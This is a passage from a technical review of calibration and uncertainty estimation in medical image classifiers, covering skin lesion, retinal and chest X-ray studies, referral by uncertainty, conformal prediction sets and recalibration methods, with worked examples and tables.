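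In the thyroid study, the Vision Transformer had the lowest average entropy on suspicious cases, meaning its scores were the most concentrated on one category. It also most often made the dangerous error of classifying a suspicious case as benign, doing so in 23 of 541 cases. MedSigLIP's scores were the most evenly spread, and it made this error in 15 cases. This fits the idea that a less confident network makes fewer confident mistakes, but a difference of eight cases could easily be due to chance.

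### Diseases missing from the training set

A network that has learned to recognise eight skin conditions can only divide its score among those eight. Softmax makes the problem worse because it depends on the differences between logits and not on their level. Suppose a network knows only melanoma and ordinary moles, and someone shows it a scar. The logits might be −3 for melanoma and −8 for a mole, which means that the image resembles neither. The melanoma score is still

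$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-8}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5}}=0.993.$$

Logits of 8 and 3, from an image with strong signs of melanoma, would give exactly the same score.

An ordinary calibration test can't detect this failure, because its images show only the diseases in the training set. The organisers of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) 2019 skin lesion challenge therefore added images of other diseases to the test set. Combalia, Codella and colleagues analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (2022). They wrote that earlier studies in which networks outperformed dermatologists had not adequately tested the networks on diseases missing from their training data.

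*Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* (2026), which still uses the challenge as a benchmark, reports 25,331 training images in eight categories and 8,238 test images, of which 2,047 belonged to none of the eight. A network that always chose one of the eight categories could classify at most 75% of the test images correctly. If its average top-label confidence were 0.90, it would be overconfident by at least 15 percentage points, however well calibrated it was on images from those eight categories.

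Combalia and colleagues report that the 25 best algorithms in the challenge labelled 47.1% of the images from untrained categories as malignant, or about 960 images if the figure covers all 2,047. The researchers warn that using such software in clinics would lead to a substantial number of unnecessary biopsies. Random guessing would produce a similar proportion of malignant labels. Three of the eight trained categories are cancers (melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma), so choosing a category at random would give a malignant label 38% of the time, or 50% if actinic keratosis, which can develop into cancer, counts as malignant.

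The participants knew in advance that they would face images from an unknown category. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data*, which describes one team's entry, lists this category among the problems that entrants had to consider. Diagnostic software in a clinic runs without advance notice that a particular patient's image is of this kind.

The algorithms often gave a wrong and alarming answer, but the 47.1% counts only diagnoses, so it does not show whether they gave those answers with a score of 0.4 or 0.99. If most of the scores were low, a referral rule could have caught many of the errors. The algorithms also date from 2019, so the percentage is not an estimate for networks now on sale. Softmax still has the same limitation, though, and a network needs some additional way to recognise unfamiliar images.

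The opposite mistake, missing a cancer that was absent from training, may be more dangerous. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition*, a conference report from 2021, describes a test with 28 images of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer. One research model never included this cancer among its five most likely diagnoses, possibly because its developers had not trained it on the disease. A second model rated five of the 28 images as low risk, but rated 62% of harmless growths of two common kinds as high risk. These are small numbers from a secondary source, but they show why a buyer needs the full list of diseases in the training set, since recalibration cannot produce a probability for a disease that the model has no output for.

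One study in the review by Kurz and colleagues compared several methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using chest X-rays. A method designed for this task did better than Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of a group of networks. Uncertainty measures that work for difficult cases of known diseases may therefore be a poor choice for detecting unknown ones.

### How many studies check calibration

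Judging by the measures listed in that review's table, six of its 22 studies report an ECE, a close variant of it or a reliability diagram. Most of the others report the AUC, or how accuracy improves after the most uncertain cases are set aside. All 22 groups set out to study uncertainty, so the share reporting calibration is probably lower among diagnostic studies in general.

Broader reviews also suggest that studies often leave out calibration, although not all of these reviews count it directly. *Radiology artificial intelligence* covers 535 deep learning studies from 2015 to 2019. The most common measures were the Dice score (which compares outlined areas in an image), the AUC and accuracy, none of which measures calibration. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, from 2021, cites a review of 23 machine learning studies in emergency departments, few of which reported calibration.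 It also cites a review that rated all 57 machine learning studies of covid-19 prediction at high risk of bias, partly because of unreported calibration.

More recent reviews suggest that practice depends on the field. *Artificial-Intelligence-Based Radiologic, Histopathologic, and Molecular Models for the Diagnosis and Classification*, a 2026 review of software for salivary gland tumours, found only one study with quantitative calibration results. Another study described its calibration method but not how well it worked. By contrast, *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection*, also from 2026, found calibration checks in a substantial proportion of studies that predicted whether liver cancer would return. Those models forecast a patient's future risk, so their developers may be more used to treating the output as a probability than developers of diagnostic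 models, who more often treat it as a label.

### Overconfidence as a finding and as a citation

Medical papers often cite the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues to say that neural networks are overconfident, but they don't always establish whether this is true of their own networks. Albzour and Lam, for example, cite it for the claim that modern networks are systematically overconfident, and report that temperature scaling moved all nine of their reliability curves towards the diagonal. Temperature scaling could have done the same if the scores had been too low, so this result doesn't show that their networks were overconfident.

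Albzour and Lam's networks may have been underconfident, because they were trained with label smoothing, a technique that sets the target for the correct category slightly below 1. With their settings and five categories, the target was 0.92. A network that output exactly this value on new images and was right 98% of the time would be underconfident by six percentage points.

Lilli and colleagues also cite the 2017 paper for the claim that deep networks tend to be overconfident, but their own diagrams show both overconfidence and underconfidence. Poyrazer and Erten cite the same paper for the claim that transformers in particular may be overconfident. The paper predates the Vision Transformer, but the claim does match their own measurements.

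The broadest support for a general pattern of overconfidence is Lambert and colleagues' review of 218 studies of uncertainty in medical image analysis, which Albzour and Lam describe as confirming that the problem is pervasive across types of image and task. The review carries more weight than a single citation from 2017, but it depends on what the original studies measured. The 22 studies covered by Kurz and colleagues suggest that even researchers who study uncertainty often leave calibration out.

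The evidence from medical images shows only that some diagnostic networks are overconfident, as three of the four thyroid networks were. Others are close to calibrated, such as MedSigLIP on thyroid cells, the averaged pneumonia networks of Caplin and colleagues, and perhaps ResNet50 on BreakHis. Much of the remaining evidence consists of ECEs reported without the direction of the miscalibration, which can't show that a network is overconfident.

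Publication habits may also exaggerate the problem. A new correction method looks more useful if the uncorrected network is badly calibrated, so researchers have a reason to start with such networks. Developers may create the opposite bias by not reporting poor calibration they find in their products.

Comparing a network's mean top-label confidence with its accuracy on the same test patients would show whether it is overconfident or underconfident on average. Researchers can calculate both numbers from the network's scores and the true diagnoses.

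## Diabetic retinopathy: does uncertainty find the errors?

In 2017, Leibig and colleagues used tens of thousands of retinal photographs to test whether a network's errors are concentrated among its most uncertain predictions. They found that Monte Carlo dropout identified errors better than the network's ordinary score did. They also concluded that the ordinary score was miscalibrated, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Later studies repeated the test with other networks and with photographs from India. On the Indian photographs, most methods found far fewer of the errors than they did on photographs from the same source as the training data.

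### The photographs and the two tasks

The main set of photographs, 35,126 for training and 53,576 for testing, came from a 2015 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Clinicians had graded each photograph as showing no retinopathy or mild, moderate, severe or proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. To test on unfamiliar data, Leibig and colleagues used Messidor, a separate public collection of 1,200 photographs.

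One network was trained to detect mild or worse retinopathy, and another to detect moderate or worse retinopathy. An eye with mild retinopathy therefore counts as diseased in the first task and healthy in the second. The second task is easier because the signs of moderate disease are more pronounced.

Both networks started from the parameters of JFnet, a network built for the Kaggle contest. JFnet takes images of both of a patient's eyes as input and uses dropout only in its last layers. Leibig and colleagues replaced those layers, added dropout after every convolutional layer and gave the network one eye at a time. From each training run they kept the version with the highest AUC on held-out images. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not their numerical values, so this choice did not favour a calibrated network.

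### One hundred runs per photograph

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which keeps a network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training so that the same photograph always gets the same score, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. In this study, each unit had a 20% chance of being off, so every run used a slightly different network.

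Leibig and colleagues ran each photograph through the network $T = 100$ times, which took less than 200 milliseconds. If $p_t$ is the disease probability from run $t$, the average and the spread are

$$\mu=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-\mu)^2}.$$

The network classified an eye as diseased if $\mu$, its average output over 100 runs, was above 0.5. The spread of those outputs, $\sigma$, measured the network's uncertainty. For one diseased eye, all 100 runs returned 1.0, so the spread was zero. For a healthy eye that the network classified correctly, the average was 0.36 and the spread was 0.14. For another healthy eye, which it wrongly classified as diseased, the average was 0.68 and the spread was 0.27.

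Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani gave the method its theoretical basis by showing that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference. A fully Bayesian network would average the predictions from every possible set of parameters, weighting each set by how well it fits the training data and the prior assumptions. The 100 reduced networks are a rough sample of those sets. The quality of the sample depends on the dropout rate, which Leibig and colleagues fixed at 20% as a compromise between accuracy and useful uncertainty. Training had trouble converging at higher rates.

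The spread depends partly on the average. Scores between 0 and 1 with an average of $\mu$ can't have a spread much above $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.50 when the average is 0.5 and 0.14 when it is 0.02. A large spread therefore tends to go with an average near 0.5. This helps explain why ranking photographs by how close $\mu$ was to 0.5 worked about as well as ranking them by $\sigma$. Much of the benefit thus came from averaging 100 scores, and a clinic could get that benefit without using the spread.

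### Accuracy and AUC after referral

To test referral, Leibig and colleagues sorted the test photographs by spread, removed the most uncertain ones as if referring them to an expert, and measured the network's performance on the rest. As a control, they removed the same number at random. On the Kaggle photographs, the network was about 87% accurate at detecting mild disease. After the most uncertain 20% were removed, its accuracy on the rest was at least 90%.

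By these percentages, the network misdiagnosed about 13 of every 100 photographs. The 80 retained photographs contained at most about 8 of those errors, so the 20 referred photographs contained at least about 5. Random referral would have caught between 2 and 3. Uncertainty therefore found errors, but more than half of them could still have been among the photographs that no expert would see. The network had correctly diagnosed about three quarters of the referred photographs.

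The AUC also rose in every setting as the share of retained photographs fell.

| Network and photographs | Disease to detect | 100% retained | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout network, Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Dropout network, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Dropout network, Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
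| Dropout network, Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| JFnet, Kaggle | Mild or worse | 0.911 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.932 |
| JFnet, Kaggle | Moderate or worse | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.956 |

The Kaggle intervals don't overlap (0.885 to 0.892 around 0.889, and 0.914 to 0.922 around 0.918), so chance can't explain the improvement. On Messidor, the networks met the minimum sensitivity and specificity for British screening without referring anyone.

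JFnet had an AUC of 0.911 for mild disease on all the photographs. The dropout network had to refer more than 20% of them to experts to match that. The two AUCs come from different sets of photographs, but they suggest that using a better network, or one that uses images of both eyes, can raise the AUC as much as referring many photographs to experts.

### Was the ordinary score miscalibrated?

Leibig and colleagues repeated the test with the ordinary score, computed with dropout turned off, and sent the photographs with disease probabilities closest to 0.5 to the expert first. For detecting mild disease on Kaggle, this did worse than random referral until about 30% of the photographs had been referred. They concluded that the ordinary probabilities were miscalibrated and that a Bayesian method was necessary. However, JFnet's ordinary score did work for referral, so the failure was not a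 general property of softmax scores.

This comparison used the AUC, which referring uncertain cases can lower even when every score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a network scores 2,200 photographs as follows.

| Disease probability | Photographs | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

The AUC over all 2,200 photographs is 0.79. The network is least sure of the 200 photographs it scores at 0.50, so the clinic refers those. They include 100 of the 220 diseased eyes, the ones that the score separated best from the healthy eyes. Among the 2,000 photographs that remain, the AUC is 0.68. Random referral would have left it at about 0.79, so this perfectly calibrated network does "worse than random".

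Accuracy, by contrast, rises after referral. With a threshold of 0.5, the network classifies 1,980 of the 2,200 photographs correctly, or 90%. After referral, it classifies 1,880 of the remaining 2,000 correctly, or 94%.

If accuracy had fallen when the least confident photographs were referred, that would have proved the scores were miscalibrated. When scores are calibrated, the accuracy of any group chosen by top-label confidence equals its average confidence. Referring the least confident photographs raises the average confidence of the rest, so their accuracy can't fall, except by chance in a small sample. In their main text, Leibig and colleagues show how accuracy changed under referral by spread, but for the ordinary score they show only the AUC. They also report no ECE or reliability diagram there.

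AUC and accuracy have also moved in opposite directions on real retinal photographs. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested an ensemble of three networks on eyes with at most moderate disease. When half of the photographs were referred to an expert, the AUC fell from 0.851 on the full set to 0.820 on the rest, while accuracy rose from 89.3% to 96.3%.

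A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. In the hypothetical example, the network calls all 2,000 retained eyes healthy, so it misses the 120 that are diseased, as it would have without referral. Accuracy rises entirely because the 200 difficult eyes are handed over, and a clinic that looked only at accuracy might not notice that the network now detects no disease. A referral study should therefore also report how many diseased patients remain among the retained cases.

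If the ordinary score referred the wrong photographs, it must have ranked them wrongly, because overconfidence alone can't explain the error. Doubling every logit makes all the scores more extreme, but the photographs with scores closest to 0.5 stay the same. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, would also leave the order of referral unchanged.

Class weighting could have disturbed the order in which eyes are referred. Balanced weights multiply the predicted odds of mild disease by about 2.7, so an eye with a true risk of 10% would get a score of 0.23, and one with a true risk of 60% would get 0.80. The clinic would refer the eye with the 10% risk first because its score is closer to 0.5. But the network's diagnosis of "healthy" for that eye has a 90% chance of being right, while its diagnosis of "diseased" for the other has only a 60% chance.

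Leibig and colleagues may well have been right that the scores were miscalibrated, since weighting gives good reason to expect that. But weighting doesn't explain why Monte Carlo dropout worked better, because its 100 scores came from the same weighted network.

The paper illustrates overconfidence with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. With dropout turned off, the network gave nearly every location a score close to 0 or 1, with a narrow band of intermediate scores between the classes. With dropout on, the band was much wider. Leibig and colleagues call the narrow band overly confident compared with the wide one. But a narrow band would be correct if the classes hardly overlapped, so testing for overconfidence requires comparing the scores with the true classes of new points.

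They also tested a Gaussian process, a statistical model with its own estimate of uncertainty, fitted to the features the network had computed. It too did worse than Monte Carlo dropout under referral, but this was not a strong test of the method, because their preferred fitting procedure failed to converge and they had to use a cruder one.

### Which eyes the network was unsure of

The most uncertain photographs were mostly borderline cases. For the network that looked for mild disease, most photographs with a high spread showed mild retinopathy or none. For the network that looked for moderate disease, most showed mild or moderate retinopathy. When the limit on the spread was low enough that the clinic would refer almost a quarter of the photographs, the mix of grades among those referred was already close to that of the whole test set. The AUC kept improving at those levels, so the spread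 didn't only measure closeness to the boundary between grades.

Leibig and colleagues also looked for patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, whose patient-level diagnosis is unclear. With a limit of 0.2 on the spread, these patients contributed nearly 20% of the referred photographs but about 8% of the retained ones. The network saw one eye at a time, so it couldn't have used the difference between the two eyes.

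Two members of the same team later compared a network's uncertainty with the judgement of doctors. In *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks in diabetic retinopathy detection*, Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues (2020) used test-time augmentation, which runs the network on several altered copies of the same photograph and measures how much the scores differ. The technique needs no dropout, so a hospital could use it with a network that someone else has trained. Ayhan and colleagues report that the resulting uncertainty was well calibrated and that experienced physicians also found the uncertain cases difficult.

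That agreement suggests the uncertainty reflects real features of the eye or the image. Referring the uncertain cases may help less, though, because the second reader may struggle with the same photographs.

Uncertainty was poor at detecting images that weren't retinas. Leibig and colleagues gave their networks 49,101 everyday photographs from ImageNet. The spread was larger on average than for retinal photographs, particularly in the network for moderate disease, but the ranges overlapped. Many retinal photographs also had a large spread, so a large spread couldn't show that an image wasn't a retina. Messidor photographs, also new to the networks, had the smallest spread of the three groups.

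A separate detector did better. This second network learned to compress and then reconstruct the 512 numbers the disease network computes just before its diagnosis. Because it was trained only on Kaggle eye images, it reconstructed the numbers from everyday photographs badly, and the large errors identified those photographs.

### Later tests on the same photographs

Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, repeated the comparison with smaller networks trained from scratch. They trained nine networks for each method and tested them on detecting moderate or worse disease. The ordinary score and Monte Carlo dropout used the same networks, so any difference between them comes from leaving dropout on during testing.

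This time, the ordinary score did only slightly better than random referral. After 30% of the photographs had gone to the expert, the AUC on the rest was 0.823 with the ordinary score, 0.820 with random referral and 0.852 with Monte Carlo dropout. The result supports the 2017 ranking of Monte Carlo dropout above the ordinary score. It doesn't directly contradict the "worse than random" finding, which concerned mild disease.

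Band and colleagues extended this work into a public benchmark called RETINA, with a much larger network (ResNet-50) and 12 methods. Gal, who helped develop Monte Carlo dropout, is an author of both studies. Both teams also tested their networks on APTOS, an Indian collection of photographs taken with different cameras and from a different population.

The table gives the share of errors that would reach the expert if the clinic referred half of the photographs, calculated from accuracy before and after referral. Random referral would catch 50% of the errors. "Home" means the Kaggle collection.

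| Method | Filos, home | Filos, India | Band, home | Band, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 56% | 52% | 82% | 55% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 72% | 63% | 86% | 55% |
| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 67% | 63% | 86% | 70% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 62% | 59% | 81% | 75% |

Mean-field variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value, and draws from those ranges to make each prediction.

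In the 2022 tests on photographs from the same source as the training data, the ordinary network's confidence score was a good guide to its errors. Accuracy rose from 88.6% on all photographs to 95.9% on the half with the most confident diagnoses. With Monte Carlo dropout it rose from 90.9% to 97.4%, but most of that advantage was present before any referral. Band and colleagues trained and tuned a separate network for each method, and the dropout network was more accurate to begin with. This result contradicts the claim that referral needs a Bayesian method, though the claim may have been true of the 2017 networks.

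The same ordinary network was badly overconfident. On test photographs from the same source as its training data, its ECE was 0.10, against 0.03 for Monte Carlo dropout. Its log-loss was 1.27, higher than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every photograph a score of 0.5. Since 88.6% of its diagnoses were correct, the average loss could reach 1.27 only if the wrong ones were extremely confident. Even if every correct diagnosis had a loss of 0.69, the maximum for a correct one, the wrong ones would have needed an average loss of 5.8, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.997.

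A network can thus give its wrong diagnoses a confidence above 0.99 and still rank them below most of its correct ones. Such a score is useful for choosing which half of the patients an expert should see, but it is unsafe for a doctor to read it as a probability.

All of these networks used class-weighted losses, as in 2017. About 19% of the Kaggle eyes had moderate or worse disease, so giving the two classes equal total weight would raise the predicted odds of disease by a factor of about four. That could explain part of the calibration error, but not a typical confidence of 0.997 in wrong diagnoses.

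### Photographs from India

The networks had higher AUCs, the usual measure, on the Indian photographs than on photographs from the same source as their training data. The ordinary network's AUC rose from 0.874 to 0.922, and almost every method passed the British minimum. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have concluded that the software had transferred well.

Confidence had almost stopped tracking accuracy, however.

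| Method | Accuracy, all | Surest 50% | Surest 30% | ECE, home | ECE, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Ensemble of three networks | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The ordinary network misdiagnosed about 130 of the roughly 880 photographs in the 30% it was most confident about. Its accuracy on this group was 85.4% (±1.2 percentage points), slightly lower than its 86.2% (±0.6) on the whole collection. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that accuracy fell. But a calibrated network would have been clearly more accurate on its most confident 30% than on the whole collection, and this one wasn't. According to the same figures, it was right about 91% of the time on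 the next most confident 20%.

Band and colleagues describe most of the methods as failing on the Indian photographs, where they say referral by uncertainty was no better than random referral. They base that judgement mainly on the AUC, which fell for 9 of the 12 methods when half of the photographs went to the expert. The ordinary network's AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.801. As the hypothetical example shows, an AUC can fall like this even when the scores have not failed. Accuracy improved at least a little for all 12 methods. The ordinary score and Monte Carlo dropout came close to failing, catching only 55% of their errors, but the ensemble and mean-field variational inference did not.

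The ECE at home would have been a poor guide to which method would find errors in India. Mean-field variational inference had the highest ECE of the 12 methods at home, yet it found errors in India much better than Monte Carlo dropout, which had one of the lowest. Variational inference was also the least accurate of the four methods in the table before any cases were referred, so a hospital comparing accuracy would probably have rejected it.

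For most methods, the ECE was higher on the Indian data in APTOS than on the home data. The photographs are a more likely cause than prevalence, because they are noisier and have visible artefacts such as blur and dark backgrounds. In the training part of APTOS, 41% of the eyes have moderate or worse disease, so prevalence alone should have made scores from a network trained with equal class weights better calibrated in India than at home. The benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the patients.

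Band and colleagues had set aside 733 of the Indian photographs. In a second round, they used these and photographs from home to choose training settings such as the dropout rate. The networks still learned only from the home photographs, but their accuracy and referrals in India both improved.

In a separate test, networks were trained only on eyes with at most moderate disease and then shown 3,524 eyes with severe or proliferative disease. The ordinary network recognised 74.4% of these as diseased and Monte Carlo dropout 86.4%. After the less certain half were referred to an expert, the figures rose to 93.2% and 99.5%. Uncertainty worked well here, perhaps because advanced disease shares many signs with moderate disease. The ordinary network still missed some severe cases with low uncertainty, which would not have been referred.

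### Sets of grades with a coverage target

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible grades, such as "moderate or severe", with a guarantee that the set contains the true grade in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. In August 2026, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi tested this with networks that sort retinal photographs into the five grades (*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*).

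The simplest version needs a trained network and a calibration set, a group of graded photographs that took no part in training. Hasan and colleagues used 366 from APTOS. For each one, the software takes the network's score for the true grade and subtracts it from 1, so a large result means that the network found the true grade unlikely. It then sorts the 366 results from small to large. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the result in position

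$$\lceil 0.9\times(366+1)\rceil = 331.$$

If that result is 0.80, the set for a new photograph contains every grade whose score is at least 0.20. For example, if a photograph gets 0.05 for no disease, 0.10 for mild, 0.50 for moderate, 0.30 for severe and 0.05 for proliferative, its set is "moderate or severe".

The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the 366. Its result is then equally likely to fall in any of the 367 possible positions among theirs. The set includes the true grade if the result falls in one of the first 331, and the chance of that is 331/367, or just over 90%.

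This argument does not require calibrated scores. A network with poor scores produces larger sets, but they still reach the target. However, new patients must resemble the calibration patients, and the guarantee holds only on average across all patients. A method can reach 90% overall while often being wrong about severe disease if it is always right about healthy eyes.

The simple version can also return a set such as "mild or severe", which skips the grade in between. Hasan and colleagues compared this version with a cumulative version, which adds grades from the highest score down until their scores total a fitted limit, and an interval version, which starts at the highest-scoring grade and adds only neighbouring ones. They trained three kinds of network on APTOS and tested them on new APTOS photographs and on 455 from IDRiD, another Indian collection. These are the results for EfficientNet-B0,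 a small convolutional network, with a target of 90%.

| Version | Sets with true grade, APTOS | Sets with true grade, IDRiD | IDRiD, severe disease only | Average grades per set, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| Cumulative | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Interval | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

With every version, the sets contained the true grade as often as promised on new APTOS photographs, but with none did they do so on IDRiD, where set size was little help in spotting the errors. With the simple version, the average set grew only from 1.20 grades to 1.39, while the share of sets without the true grade rose from under 10% to 34%. A clinic that referred patients with large sets would have missed many of these errors.

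The worst results were for severe disease, which made up about 5% of the training photographs but 18% of IDRiD. The simple version left the true grade out of its set for 71.0% of the eyes with severe disease, but there were only 84 such eyes, so the estimate is imprecise (range 57% to 84%). The interval version did better, partly because severe disease lies between two other grades, so an interval that reaches both neighbours must include it. It did no better than the simple version for proliferative disease, which is at the end of the scale.

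With ResNet-50 and a coverage target of 95%, the interval version reached 94.5% for severe disease, but its sets contained an average of 3.03 of the five grades. A set like "mild, moderate or severe" is probably correct, but a clinic can't use it to decide whether the patient needs to see a specialist.

A third test used a Vision Transformer and 1,744 photographs from Messidor-2, a collection related to the one in the 2017 study. With a target of 90%, the cumulative version included the true grade 92.0% of the time on APTOS but 63.2% on Messidor-2, where the interval version included it 67.6% of the time. Results also varied widely between five training runs of the same network. Hasan and colleagues found that the log-loss rose sharply on both outside collections, while the ECE didn't consistently get worse, so a hospital could not have detected the failure of the prediction sets from a stable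 ECE.

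## Correcting miscalibrated scores

A developer whose network fails a calibration check can adjust its scores, train it differently, or average several predictions for each patient. Developers usually start by adjusting the scores, which is called recalibration, because it doesn't change the network and takes seconds to fit. Recalibration requires a calibration set, a group of patients with known diagnoses who are not in the training set or the final test set.

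### Platt scaling

Platt scaling passes the scores through a logistic curve with two parameters. If $z$ is the network's logit for "diseased", the corrected disease probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta z)}}.$$

The developer picks the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that give the lowest log-loss on the calibration set. This fit is the same regression that statisticians use to measure the calibration slope. $\beta$ stretches or shrinks the logits, and $\alpha$ shifts them all by the same amount, which multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. Platt scaling can therefore undo class weighting. Balanced weights at a prevalence of 27% multiply the odds by 2.70, and an $\alpha$ of −0.99 divides them by 2.70.

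The hypothetical network B gives disease probabilities of 0.01, 0.60 and 0.99 to three groups in which 5%, 40% and 80% of patients have the disease. The best fit is $\alpha=-0.70$ and $\beta=0.47$, which changes the scores to 0.05, 0.38 and 0.81.

Platt scaling needs little data because it fits only two parameters. Rajaraman, Ganesan and Antani (2022) call this its main benefit in *Deep learning model calibration for improving performance in class-imbalanced medical image classification*. The method fails when the true relationship doesn't follow a logistic curve. Their version of the formula uses the predicted probability as $z$ instead of the logit, so no choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leaves the scores unchanged, and the correction distorts a network that was already calibrated.

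Beta calibration avoids this problem with a third parameter. For a disease probability $s$, the corrected log-odds are

$$c+a\log s-b\log(1-s).$$

With $a=b=1$ and $c=0$, the formula leaves the scores unchanged. If $a=b$, it is the same as Platt scaling on logits.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax step:

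$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers the top-label confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Developers usually choose the $T$ with the lowest log-loss on the calibration set, although Penso cites evidence that choosing the $T$ with the lowest ECE gives better calibration.

In a two-class network, a logit of 4 gives a disease probability of 0.98. Dividing the logit by a temperature of $T=2$ gives a logit of 2 and a probability of 0.88. The diagnosis is still "diseased", because dividing a positive number by 2 leaves it positive. With more classes, the largest logit stays the largest after division, so the top label never changes.

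Correcting a network's scores can change decisions at some thresholds. For example, a patient with a logit of −4 might have a predicted disease probability of 0.02 before the correction and 0.12 after it. A clinic that recalls everyone above 0.05 would recall this patient based on the new score but not the old one. Anyone who recalibrates a network therefore has to review every threshold the clinic set using the old scores.

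Temperature scaling needs even less data than Platt scaling, but it can only make all the scores more extreme or all of them less extreme. The best temperature for network B is 2.0, which gives 0.09, 0.55 and 0.91. These are still too high in every group. No temperature could bring the middle group down to its true 40%, because a positive logit stays positive at any temperature and so gives a probability above 0.5. For the same reason, temperature scaling can't undo class weighting or a change in prevalence.

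### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the correction except that a higher score never means a lower risk. It finds the function $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i\bigl(y_i-m(s_i)\bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad m(s_i)\le m(s_j)\ \text{whenever}\ s_i<s_j,$$

where $s_i$ is a patient's score and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The software sorts the patients by score and starts with each patient's own outcome as the estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, it merges the two groups and gives both their average, and it repeats this until the estimates never fall.

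Suppose six patients have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and only the second, fifth and sixth have the disease. The second patient's outcome is higher than the third's, so the software merges them and then adds the fourth. The corrected scores are 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. Any future patient who scores above 0.8 would get a disease probability of 100% based on two people, and one healthy patient with that score would make the log-loss infinite.

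The three methods give these results for network B:

| Patients | Share diseased | Original score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Isotonic regression is exact here because the patients have only three different scores and the table uses the same patients for fitting and checking. A real network gives nearly every patient a different score, so each step of the fitted curve may depend on only a few patients. Spline calibration fits a flexible curve but penalises sharp bends.

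### Recalibration after imbalanced training

Rajaraman and colleagues tested Platt, beta and spline calibration on networks trained on too few images of diseased patients. They used retinal photographs from APTOS and chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, half of which showed signs of tuberculosis. They kept the number of healthy training images fixed and varied the number of diseased ones. The test sets, of 600 photographs and 200 X-rays, always had equal numbers of healthy and diseased images. This table gives the ECE on the test images.

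| Training images (diseased / healthy) | Uncorrected | Platt | Beta | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 200 / 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.045 |
| Retina, 600 / 1,000 | 0.106 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Retina, 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| X-ray, 45 / 226 | 0.324 | 0.083 | 0.102 | 0.079 |
| X-ray, 136 / 226 | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| X-ray, 226 / 226 | 0.138 | 0.046 | 0.067 | 0.055 |

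All three corrections reduced the error in every setting, but the table can't show which is best. With ten bins and evenly spread scores, a perfectly calibrated network would still have an ECE of about 0.04 on 600 images and 0.07 on 200 by chance. Most of the corrected values are no higher than this. Rajaraman and colleagues don't state which images they used to fit the corrections. If these included test images, the corrected ECEs are too low.

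The networks with the fewest diseased training images gave disease probabilities that were far too low. The X-ray network trained on 45 tuberculosis cases classified all 200 test images as healthy at a threshold of 0.5. Recalibration raised its accuracy from 50% to 60.5%, and the corresponding retinal network's from 74.2% to 81.2%.

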